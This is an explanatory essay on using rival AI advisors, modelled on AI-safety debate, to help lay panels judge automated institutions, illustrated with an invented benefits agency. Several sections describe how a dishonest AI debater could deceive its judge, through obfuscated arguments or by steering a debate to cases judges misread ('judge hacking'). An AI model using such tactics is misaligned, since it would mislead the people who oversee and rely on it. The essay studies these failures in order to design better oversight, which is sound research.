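# Rival AI advisors and public understanding of automated institutions

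## What is proposed, and how it differs from AI debate in training

Rival AI advisors are a proposed aid for people who have to judge institutions that run on software. An automated institution is a public body or firm whose decisions about people come wholly or largely from software, such as a tax office whose algorithm picks the returns to audit or a bank whose model grants and refuses loans. Two AI systems would take opposing sides on how such an institution works and argue before citizens or a court, who would decide which side is right. The proposal draws on adversarial procedure, familiar from English and American trials, in which opposing parties find and present the evidence and a neutral judge or jury decides. It also draws on "debate", a method that AI researchers devised for supervising AI systems while training them.

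People who want to challenge an automated decision often get stuck before anyone weighs the merits of their case. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders who confront AI in court, draws on earlier findings about why. Plaintiffs in civil courts lacked documentation of the system, had trouble persuading courts to hear them, and lacked expertise that the courts would recognise. Interviews with civil servants in Amsterdam suggested that citizens can also find it hard to understand the metrics used to measure a model's performance. When people do get an explanation, it typically comes from the party that created the system, according to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions,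 argues that this could get worse as AI takes over administration and justice. Citizens may find government decisions ever harder to understand or criticise, and any review of those decisions may depend on yet more AI.

### A benefits agency and two advisors

In an invented example, a benefits agency pays 800 pounds a month to people without work and takes off 50 pence for every pound they earn that month. Its software checks past claims against tax records, which hold only yearly totals. The software therefore divides each total by twelve and treats the result as the claimant's earnings in every month of the year.

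Dana claims benefit from January to June, when she earns nothing. In July she finds a job at 1,600 pounds a month and stops claiming. She owes the agency nothing. But the software averages her 9,600 pounds of earnings over the whole year, which gives 800 pounds a month. At that income she would have been entitled to only 400 pounds a month from January to June, so the agency sends her a bill for 2,400 pounds. The calculation would have been right for a claimant who earned the same amount every month.

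The agency says its software reclaims only what people owe, but claimants' groups disagree. The government picks fifteen citizens by lot to decide one question, whether the software correctly identifies overpayments. If they decide it does not, the agency must stop sending the bills. One AI advisor argues for the agency and another for the claimants. An AI advisor is an AI system that explains or argues about a question to a person who must decide it. Each of the fifteen citizens is a lay judge, a person who must decide which side is right without expertise in the disputed matter.

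When the two advisors argue for opposing answers and the panel picks one, the procedure is a debate. If only the agency's advisor appeared, the procedure would be close to what researchers call consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy to isolate the effect of the second advisor. Consultancy also resembles current practice, in which a system's creator explains it, except that an experimenter makes sure the consultant sometimes defends the wrong answer, whereas an agency will nearly always defend itself.

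Suppose also that both advisors can read the program and all the case files, but the panel can't because it lacks the time and training. This is called information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters can see facts or documents that the judge cannot. Researchers often create it on purpose, as a stand-in for the gap in ability they expect between future AI systems and the people who supervise them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, the debaters read a whole short story and the judge does not.

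### Where the idea comes from

The AI side of the idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI. The paper addresses the problem of judging answers that are too hard for a person to check. An ordinary Go player can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is a good one. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays the best reply it can find, and the two copies play on to the end of the game, a novice can see which one won by counting the score.

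They proposed the same treatment for questions in ordinary language. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose the one who "said the most useful true thing". One agent's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when neither agent expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

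All of this rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues offered a proof about idealised judges and a small test with images, and said that whether the claim holds in any real setting is an empirical question. Experiments with human judges have followed, the most recent by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2018, Irving and colleagues also noted that in legal argument, experts explain things to judges and juries who know nothing about the field, and that understanding better when this reaches the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

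Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) deals more directly with advice. It recommends that people who consult very capable question-answering systems use several to propose answers and several others to criticise them, since a single critic can be enough to expose a misleading answer. (His reasons for thinking that such systems would not collude are discussed with the economic models of advocacy.) Drexler also drew a distinction that poses a problem for rival advisors. An advisor optimised to bring about a result will tend to give advice that clients accept, even if that means understating the risks, whereas one optimised for how things go if the client accepts gains nothing by making acceptance more likely. An advisor that wins when a panel votes its way is plainly of the first, manipulative kind. Drexler expected competition between developers to make this problem worse, because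 the most appealing advice will often be harmful. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They answered that the opponent is there to point out the deception, but this depends entirely on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Kulveit and colleagues add a public purpose. One of their measures for strengthening human influence would require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law and institutional processes on their own. Another is to develop AI delegates who can "advocate for people's interest with high fidelity". Each measure gets one sentence in their list, which does not include delegates arguing against each other before a judge.

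Other writers have come close to this proposal. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) reviews proposals for making automated decisions open to challenge. In all of them the challenger is human, sometimes with a representative or as part of a class action. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) sketches an AI interface that would explain an agency's decisions to claimants and help them appeal, and warns that the agency could slant the explanations to discourage appeals. An opposing advisor might be one remedy, but the sketch includes only one system.

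Some schemes give AI a larger role than advising. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give each citizen an AI delegate that votes on legislation according to its owner's preferences, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes a working platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges, which would make the AI a judge rather than an advocate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to lower the barriers to public discussion while leaving the choice to people. A panel that hears rival advisors also keeps the choice, but its AIs act as advocates, whereas Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help with the discussion itself.

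No known published scheme combines rival AI advocates, lay judges, and an automated institution as the subject of dispute, though one may exist. For now, the proposal takes its format from Irving and colleagues, its use of competing critics from Drexler, and its aim from Kulveit and colleagues.

### From the training run to the hearing room

When AI debate is used in training, nobody acts on the verdict. The judge's choice raises or lowers an agent's reward, and developers hope that after many rounds the agents answer honestly because dishonest answers kept losing. People don't need to judge most of the debates, since developers can train a second model to predict human verdicts. Once training is over, the system can give its answer without a debate. An occasional wrong verdict probably does little harm as long as the verdicts favour the truth overall. In Dana's case, the verdict decides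 what she owes. If the panel errs, she pays 2,400 pounds that she doesn't owe, even if panels are usually right.

Uncertainty is also easier to handle in training. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges give probabilities, so a judge who learned little from a debate can report low confidence. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. The fifteen citizens could give probabilities too, but the agency must either send the bills or not, so someone has to decide in advance which side wins when the panel can't tell.

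Debate in training also differs from public debate in who chooses the question and the sides. In training, developers pick the questions and each agent picks its own answer, which may be the same as its opponent's. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage over legal argument, because no agent is rewarded for defending an answer it knows to be false. In a public dispute the sides are already set, and the agency's advisor has to defend the software whatever it finds in the code. Experiments are closer to the public version in this respect, since researchers commonly assign the sides. The wording of the question matters too. "Does the software divide correctly?" and "Does the software correctly identify overpayments?" have different answers, and an agency that could choose would ask the first.

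In training, the two debaters can be copies of one model with the same computing power, so who pays for them hardly matters. This equality is important because an agent that is much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues also suggested giving the debaters access to each other's internal activations, which ought to make intentional lies trivial to discover, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a version in which a debater can win by showing evidence of problematic reasoning inside its rival. It is hard to imagine an agency's supplier agreeing to such access. Outside the laboratory, somebody pays for each advisor, and the agency can probably pay more than Dana can.

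The agency also holds the files. In training, the debaters have an advantage over the judge, but both see the same material. In public, one debater may also have an advantage over the other, if the claimants' advisor never gets the program or the records. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the context the agents reveal can't be a lie, and that there is no useful debate about a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin. The assumption that both advisors can read everything therefore matters, and a real panel would need some power to make the agency disclose its program and records.

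Debate in training is meant for questions the judge can't check, so the judge never learns the right answer, though researchers run experiments on questions with known answers. In public life, the answer may come out later. Payslips would settle Dana's own case within minutes, and an audit might settle the general question years later. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes human commissions that rule on the conduct of AI systems and could revise a ruling once later harm or deception came to light. They would have better AI tools by then, so a system that fooled them today would face closer scrutiny afterwards. For a benefits panel, this would mean reopening the verdict when the audit arrives. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that they have no full answer to an AI system that tries to influence the later commission too.

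Last, training repeats the game many times. Each agent faces an opponent that improves along with it, and developers can watch for problems, such as both agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then losing to one that starts lying again. The panel hears its dispute only once. But the company that sells the agency its advisor may sell to other agencies and see hundreds of panels, while most claimants see one. The company's side would then learn more about what sways a panel, which would make judge hacking easier. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors and biases rather than by being right. Some of the laboratory's checks would still work with a panel. Organisers could hold the hearing twice with the speaking order reversed, or ask the panel for its opinion after every statement. If the panel's opinion is still swinging with each new statement at the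 end, the debate has not converged and the verdict deserves little trust.

### Right verdicts and understanding

Verdict accuracy is how often judges pick the correct side. It doesn't measure how well they understand the matter afterwards, and the benefits panel could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose the claimants' advisor compares Dana's payslips, which show no earnings in March, with the software's record, which shows 800 pounds. The agency's advisor has no reply, and the panel votes, correctly, that the software gets overpayments wrong. But several members leave believing that the software misreads payslips, or that a clerk typed in a wrong figure. They couldn't tell a neighbour with a steady wage that the calculation is right for him, or warn a roofer who works only in summer. They might well accept a promise of more careful data entry as a fix.

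Now suppose the panel understands the averaging perfectly and could work out Dana's bill on paper. The agency's advisor adds that an officer compares every bill with monthly payslips before it goes out. The panel believes this and finds for the agency, but the officers stopped doing these checks two years ago. One could fairly object that people with a false belief about the checks don't fully understand the agency. But understanding comes in degrees, and these fifteen people reach the wrong verdict even though they know more about how the software works than the panel in the earlier case did.

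In the original debate proposal, a right verdict without understanding counts as success. An amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching who wins, with no idea why any move was good. Irving and colleagues give a harder case from mathematics, in which a judge who has never heard of a free functor can still see that one statement about free functors follows from three others, and pick the winner on that basis. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people really are good at checking logic with words they don't understand. They also considered judges who can follow only three statements at a time out of a hundred, which in theory is enough. A debate follows one line of argument through a large tree of possible ones, so the judge sees the decisive objection and little else. A panel that hears about Dana's payslips for an hour may learn nothing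 about how the agency handles appeals.

This does not matter for training a model, because the developers need only the signal. Dana too may care only about the verdict. It does matter for the aim that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since people who can vote correctly only after hearing two advisors will need two advisors again next time. Accuracy and understanding also need separate tests. A researcher needs only the right answer to check the panel's verdict. To test whether the panel understood, the researcher would have to give its members the earnings of three new claimants and ask which ones the software will bill.

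## What computer science proves about two rival debaters

The claim behind debate is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Computer scientists have proved versions of this claim by replacing the human judge with a simple program and working out which questions the program could settle by watching two debaters. Each proof holds only under certain conditions, and a panel of fifteen citizens would not meet some of them.

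### The rules of the game

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, an agent has to stick to its answer. If one agent answers Alaska to the holiday question, the other answers Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the first loses, because Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. An agent also loses if its opponent refutes just one of its points, however good the others are. In human debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any of the other side's points unanswered. Losing on a single refuted point keeps debates short, because the agents can go straight to the point they disagree about most. But some judges may find this rule unnatural, and may go on believing an agent's moving argument after its weak one is refuted.

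Irving and colleagues' small test with images shows why the agents should state their answers first. The judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. Given six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, then saw the whole image and took turns revealing one true pixel each. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could adapt its story. With only four pixels the gap was wider, at 85.2% against 59.7%. The debaters had full access to the judge, so the liar could work out exactly how to fool it. People judging arguments may behave quite differently from a program judging pixels.

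### What a second advisor adds

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Its version of the debate game gives the judge polynomial time. The number of steps the judge takes may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, but may not double with each added character.

Such a judge can use one advisor who hands over a proof to settle the problems in a class called NP, where a yes answer has a proof short enough for the judge to check. One example is whether the benefits software has ever billed someone who owed nothing. If it has, the advisor can produce Dana's file and the judge can see that she owed nothing. If it hasn't, the advisor has no such file, and the judge must either read every case or take the advisor's word.

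With two advisors and enough rounds, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting a vast collection, because the computer only has to remember which item it has reached and the count so far. Another is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. PSPACE contains everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe it contains much more, though nobody has proved it.

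The short proof by Irving and colleagues uses a known result, that any PSPACE problem can be turned into a game in which two players take turns and a simple check at the end decides the winner. The first player can always win if the answer to the problem is yes, and the second can if it is no. In a debate, the two debaters play this game, and the judge only has to carry out the final check.

A 1992 theorem shows that a single advisor can go beyond NP and reach all of PSPACE if the judge can cross-question it with random challenges. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when the problem involves consulting a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can write down. Human judgement is such a black box, and a second advisor gets around the difficulty by challenging the first. However, *How to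 Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-advisor methods for black-box problems.

All of this assumes optimal play, meaning that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on what can be learned through debate, since a winning strategy is of little use if training never finds it.

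### A million case files and one lay judge

Suppose the benefits agency's software has handled 1,048,576 cases, and the panel must decide how much money the agency has wrongly reclaimed in total. In each case, the amount wrongly reclaimed is whatever the agency billed beyond what the claimant's payslips show she owed. In Dana's case, that is the whole bill of 2,400 pounds. The true total is 50 million pounds, but the agency's advisor says it is 48 million.

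The agency's advisor must state the total, a subtotal for the first half of the files and another for the second half, and the panel checks that the subtotals add up to the total. The claimants' advisor, acting as the critic, then picks the half whose subtotal it disputes. The agency's advisor splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and the critic picks again. Each step halves the number of files in dispute, so after 20 steps only one is left. A lay judge reads that file and compares the bill with the payslips. If the agency's figure for the file is right, the agency's advisor wins. Otherwise, the critic wins.

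In one such game, with most of the steps left out, the figures might be:

| Files in dispute | Agency advisor's figure (pounds) | True figure (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 48,000,000 | 50,000,000 |
| 524,288 | 27,000,000 | 29,000,000 |
| 262,144 | 13,000,000 | 15,000,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 1 (Dana's) | 0 | 2,400 |

The agency's advisor can't get rid of its lie. If both subtotals were true, their sum would be true too, so a false total means at least one subtotal is false. In the table, the advisor gives the true figure of 21 million for the second half and hides all the missing 2 million in the first. The critic picks the first half, and the advisor faces the same problem there. As long as the critic always picks a half with a false figure, the figure for the last file is false too.

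A false accusation fails for a similar reason. If the agency's advisor had said 50 million and given true subtotals, the critic would still have had to dispute one of them. The advisor could then have split that subtotal truthfully, and so on down to a single file, where the payslips would confirm the agency's figure.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to some very large limit. The judge does a little addition and finally checks whether one number is prime, while the debaters do all the heavy computation.

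However, the game works only if both advisors have all the files and the agency's advisor cannot change a figure after stating it. A single wrong choice can also make the critic lose. If it had picked the second half in the table, the agency's advisor could have answered truthfully from then on and won with a false total. Even an agency advisor that made an honest mistake of one pound in a single file would lose to a critic that noticed.

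A win for the critic also doesn't show that the critic's own figure is right. If the claimants' advisor had said the total was 70 million, it would still have beaten the agency's 48 million, and a panel that then adopted 70 million would have been further from the truth than before. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) argues more generally that debate makes the strong assumption that one of the two sides defends the correct answer, but supervision matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any of the AI systems.

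### Claims that don't split

The halving game works because a total is the sum of its parts. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether debate gives the right result when considerations don't combine so simply.

Suppose the agency's advisor claims that the system is fair. The two advisors may agree on all the numbers. Perhaps 2% of bills are wrong in each region of the country, and nearly all of the wrong ones go to people with seasonal work. The agency's advisor calls this fair because every region has the same error rate, and the claimants' advisor calls it unfair because seasonal workers bear almost all the errors. Splitting the files in half won't help, because the advisors don't disagree about any file. If the panel or a law first defines fairness as equal error rates for seasonal and steady workers, the question can again be settled by counting, and the game can go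 ahead. But people have to choose that definition, because the theorem doesn't supply one.

Irving and colleagues note that questions about statistics also need groups the judge can understand. "Files 1 to 524,288" is clear enough. But if the software sorts claimants by a score computed from hundreds of variables, a panel may not know what a subtotal for one band of scores refers to.

### When the honest side can't find the flaw

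The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find an opponent's error. Real debaters can't always do this, so a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need an impossibly long time to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, following Barnes and Christiano, call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example with prime numbers. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the product is prime. It splits the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, so it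 has to guess. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten more, and so on, until the judge is looking at a single number that almost certainly isn't a factor. The dishonest debater wins, even though both debaters knew from the start that its claim was false.

The claimants' advisor would be in the same position if it couldn't read all the files. Suppose it knows from a reliable survey of claimants that the true total is above 48 million pounds, but the agency lets it see only the file left at the end. It has to guess at every halving. If no wrong bill is larger than 2,400 pounds, the agency's advisor must understate at least 834 files to hide 2 million pounds. Random guesses would lead to one of those files about once in 1,257 games.

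An honest advisor with a long argument has the opposite problem. Its opponent can say that the argument must contain an error without being able to say where, and to the judge this sounds just like the same complaint made honestly. The difficulty also arose unprompted in earlier experiments in which people debated physics problems, so it isn't confined to number theory.

### Two repairs

The method in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper avoids the problem by making one debater write out its whole argument. The other debater then names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To stop the first debater from changing its story, the second can question separate copies of it that haven't seen the rest of the debate. The honest side can always win with a reasonable amount of computing, even if the liar's computing power is unlimited. When human judgements are consistent,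 the judge needs a fixed number of them, however long the argument is. In the prime example, the liar would have to write out a check of every range down to the last number, and there are far too many numbers for that.

This would suit the benefits dispute quite well. The agency's advisor could publish a worked calculation for each of the 1,048,576 cases, and the claimants' advisor could point to Dana's. But the method works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, in steps a person could check. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer explain how and why every piece of a program works, so that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.

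The 2025 paper proposes prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require this. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then name a subclaim whose probability is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and break that subclaim down further. The prover earns points in proportion to the error, but only if it got the direction right. At the last step, a human judgement shows how far off the estimator was.

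Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false, which already implies that the overall claim is false. To score, the prover has to find a probability that is badly wrong. But whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, and the estimator rated it 90% likely to be true, so the error is only ten percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the error falls to about one point. The prover scores almost nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps it.

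An honest prover can win if it can answer all the subquestions and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. In the paper's example, two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Even if a sixth of all the studies were flawed, half would still support it, so the conclusion that most studies favour the drug is fairly stable. Similarly, "most of the bills are right" can be a stable claim, but "every bill is right" isn't, because one wrong bill would overturn it. An honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish these from false ones. The original version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

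Even without stability, an honest estimator can hold its own on average with computing power not too far above the prover's. But the theorem's bound on the extra computing grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round. Ten subclaims would mean a factor of about a billion, so the argument has to split into only a few parts at a time.

The estimator's guarantee also applies only on average, over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that the scores reward debaters for learning to answer correctly, not that the judge can always tell which debater is right. This is enough for training, but not for a panel deciding a single case.

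### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits, or yes-or-no symbols, a judge must look at to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so it is around 20 for an input of a million bits.

One debater writes out every step of the judge's checking, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. The halving game is similar, because the critic's 20 choices between two halves together give the number of a single file. The judge can't do much better, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower limit of about 20 for any question of that size whose answer could depend on any part of the input.

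A panel of citizens would have to read more than 20 bits. A case file with a year of payslips contains thousands of bits, and people need some explanation of what they are looking at. The result also again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when they don't, and whether debates between actual language models would need so little reading.

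### Judges who make mistakes

The 2018 theorem and the 2026 reading result both assume that the judge does the final check correctly. The 2026 paper also considers a judge that may be wrong up to a third of the time, but those errors come from choosing at random which bits to read. The judge still reads each bit perfectly, and choosing at random barely reduces the number of bits it must read.

The 2023 paper models human error more closely by allowing judges to be inconsistent. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the other debater objects, the raters vote, and the first debater wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. The honest side then wins at least three times in five, provided that small shifts in the raters' answers can't shift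 the final answer by much more. Holding the debate 101 times and going with the majority would raise this to about 98%. But the proof requires a very large, though fixed, number of human judgements. By the paper's formula, the verifier would need about 20 million samples of human judgement on the one disputed step, even if the final answer shifts no more than the raters' answers do. A tighter proof might reduce that number.

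Inconsistent judges are also an easier problem than judges who are reliably wrong about certain things. In the halving game, the critic can choose which file the game ends on. Suppose the agency's total is true, but judges misread one file in a thousand, perhaps because the payslips are in an unusual format. That is about a thousand of the 1,048,576 files. A dishonest critic that knows which ones they are can steer the game to one of them and win every time, which would be judge hacking. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong on a limited set of questions. The 2025 paper treats human judgement as the truth and leaves systematic errors to future work.

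Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, finding out who judges well, and training people to judge better. If the fifteen members of the benefits panel made mistakes independently, and each had a 20% chance of misreading the last file, the majority would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. But if they all believe that yearly pay divided by twelve is a fair measure of what someone earned each month, they will all misread Dana's file in the same way.

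## What economic models say about interested advocates

The halving game works because both advisors can read every file and neither can fake one. Economists who study advocacy ask what happens when each side chooses what to reveal. Their basic model concerns verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but not fake, because the judge can check it. A signed audit report comes close, since the agency can withhold it but can't change the figures.

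In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is shrewd, and may not be enough if the decision-maker is naive.

### One advocate and a report in a drawer

Suppose the agency's auditors have checked the software and recorded in a report what share of its bills are wrong. The share is 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40%, and before the hearing the panel thinks each figure equally likely. The agency will pay compensation in proportion to the panel's estimate of the share, so it wants a low estimate. Only the agency's advisor appears, and it can either show the report or say nothing.

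A naive panel treats silence as no news and keeps its estimate of the error rate at the average, 20%. The agency will then show reports of 0 or 10% and hide reports of 30 or 40%. As a result, the panel underestimates the error rate by 10 or 20 points when the software is at its worst.

A sceptical panel asks why the agency is silent, and reasons as follows:

1. An agency with a report of 0 or 10% would show it, because that beats an estimate of 20%. Silence therefore means 20, 30 or 40%, which average 30%.
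2. But an agency with a report of 20% would show it to avoid an estimate of 30%. That leaves 30 and 40%, which average 35%.
3. An agency with a report of 30% would show it to avoid an estimate of 35%. Silence can only mean 40%.

Economists call this unravelling. The panel learns the true figure in every case, even though its single advisor would often have preferred to hide it.

For this to hold, Milgrom and Roberts require the judge to think strategically and to know a good deal about the facts at issue and what the party wants. A panel that doesn't know the auditors keep an error record will find nothing odd in the agency's silence. Laboratory experiments can test whether ordinary people make the inference even when they have the information.

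The panel must also be sure that the report exists. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, points out that unravelling fails when a judge can't verify what the parties know. If there is an even chance that the auditors never did the check, some silent agencies are honest, and a perfectly sceptical panel should estimate about 24% when it hears nothing. An agency with a report of 30 or 40% can then stay silent, and the panel can't tell it from the honest ones.

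### What a second advocate adds

Now suppose the claimants' advisor has the same report and wants a high estimate. The panel is naive again and will guess 20% if nobody shows it the report. If the true figure is 0 or 10%, the agency's advisor produces the report. If it is 30 or 40%, the claimants' advisor does. If it is 20%, neither produces it, and the panel's guess is right.

The panel gets the right answer every time without any strategic thinking, because a wrong estimate is always too high or too low, and one of the two advisors gains by correcting it. Milgrom and Roberts state more generally that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and shrewdness, which is encouraging for lay judges.

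But competition easily fails to bring out a fact that neither side benefits from disclosing. Suppose the auditors also found that the software misses many people who really were overpaid. Disclosing this would make the agency look careless and could bring the claimants' advisor's clients more bills, so neither side mentions it and a naive panel never hears of it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in settings like this, the judge may need to be sceptical as well as hear from competing parties.

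Opposed parties may also stay silent because of the cost of reporting. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016), each side knows the truth but has to pay to present it, for example for a certified audit. If the panel would estimate 20% without a report, and the cost of reporting matters as much to each side as a five-point shift in that estimate, neither side will report a figure between 15% and 25%. Those may well be the most common figures, so the panel will often receive no report.

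Emons and Fluet show that a judge can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one side. If only the agency may report, the judge takes its silence as a bad sign and raises the estimate, so only high error rates stay hidden. Suppose error rates near 20% are the most common and the probability falls evenly to zero at 0% and 40%. With only the agency reporting, a panel would hear nothing in about 28% of cases, compared with 44% when both sides may report. But the hidden rates would be more spread out, so the panel's guesses about them would be further off, and its overall squared error would be slightly higher. Barring a side helps only when middling rates are common enough, and it doesn't help when reporting costs nothing.

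### Evidence that takes work to find

In these models the parties already know the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will work to find them when nobody can see how hard an investigator searches and rewards can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose there may be evidence that the software bills people too much, and separate evidence that it bills them too little. If only one kind turns up, the panel orders a correction. If both or neither turn up, it leaves the software alone. An investigator who is rewarded whenever the panel orders a correction has little reason to look for both kinds, because a second find cancels the first. If each search costs 100 pounds and succeeds 40% of the time, the chance of a reward is 40% after one search and only 48% after two. The second search is worth doing only if the reward is at least 1,250 pounds, which means paying the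 investigator at least 600 pounds on average for 200 pounds of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward of this kind would make one person do both.

Two advocates, each rewarded for a correction in one direction, don't have this problem. Each has a 24% chance of winning, so a reward of about 417 pounds is enough. The average total payment is then 200 pounds, which just covers the searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that pay for information as well as for the decision, where partisan agents again cost less than impartial ones.

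This argument is about wages, and it may matter less for AI advisors, which can search many files cheaply. But developers still have to reward something when they train an advisor. A single "neutral" system rewarded for getting panels to order changes would have the same incentive to skip the second search.

Other models are less favourable to advocates. In Kim's model, the court is more uncertain and its decisions are less accurate when litigants provide their own experts than under a centralised system. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares adversarial procedure with inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge or an official investigator directs the search for evidence. In this comparison, the adversarial court uses each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while an idealised inquisitor averages a sample. The parties have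 better information but the inquisitor is neutral, and neither system is better in general.

### When one side knows more

The agency holds the files, so its advisor will usually know more than the claimants' advisor. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, suggests that a judge can make use of this imbalance. He compares two opposing parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. In his model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof, deciding in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

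Some invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose the software is right in 100 of 200 hearings and wrong in the other 100. When it is right, the agency's advisor can prove it 90% of the time, so nobody proves anything in 10 of those hearings. When it is wrong, the claimants' advisor can prove it only 30% of the time, so nobody proves anything in 70.

If the panel hears no proof, the software is probably wrong. A panel that finds for the claimants in such cases makes 10 mistakes in 200 hearings. A panel that finds for the agency, as the burden of proof in an ordinary lawsuit would usually require, makes 70. An investigator who found the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two advisors' rates, and tossed a coin otherwise would make about 40.

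The panel can use this without understanding the software, as long as it knows that the agency would probably have proof if the software worked. It can therefore reach good verdicts even when the two opposing advisors have very unequal access to the files, but only if the rules put the burden of proof on the better-informed side, which usually has more influence over those rules.

Pesendorfer (2006) and a co-author reach a similar conclusion about money in a draft paper on two advocates who pay to inform a voter. The best burden of proof favours the advocate with higher costs, and the voter gains if the other advocate's costs rise. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that each side's investigation is limited mainly by its own wealth.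 Real disputes with agencies tend to go wrong because of that limit.

### Stretching the truth

Advocates without perfect evidence can usually exaggerate instead of staying silent. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet assume that each party's cost of exaggerating rises with the square of the exaggeration, since a bigger exaggeration needs more documents and more expensive experts.

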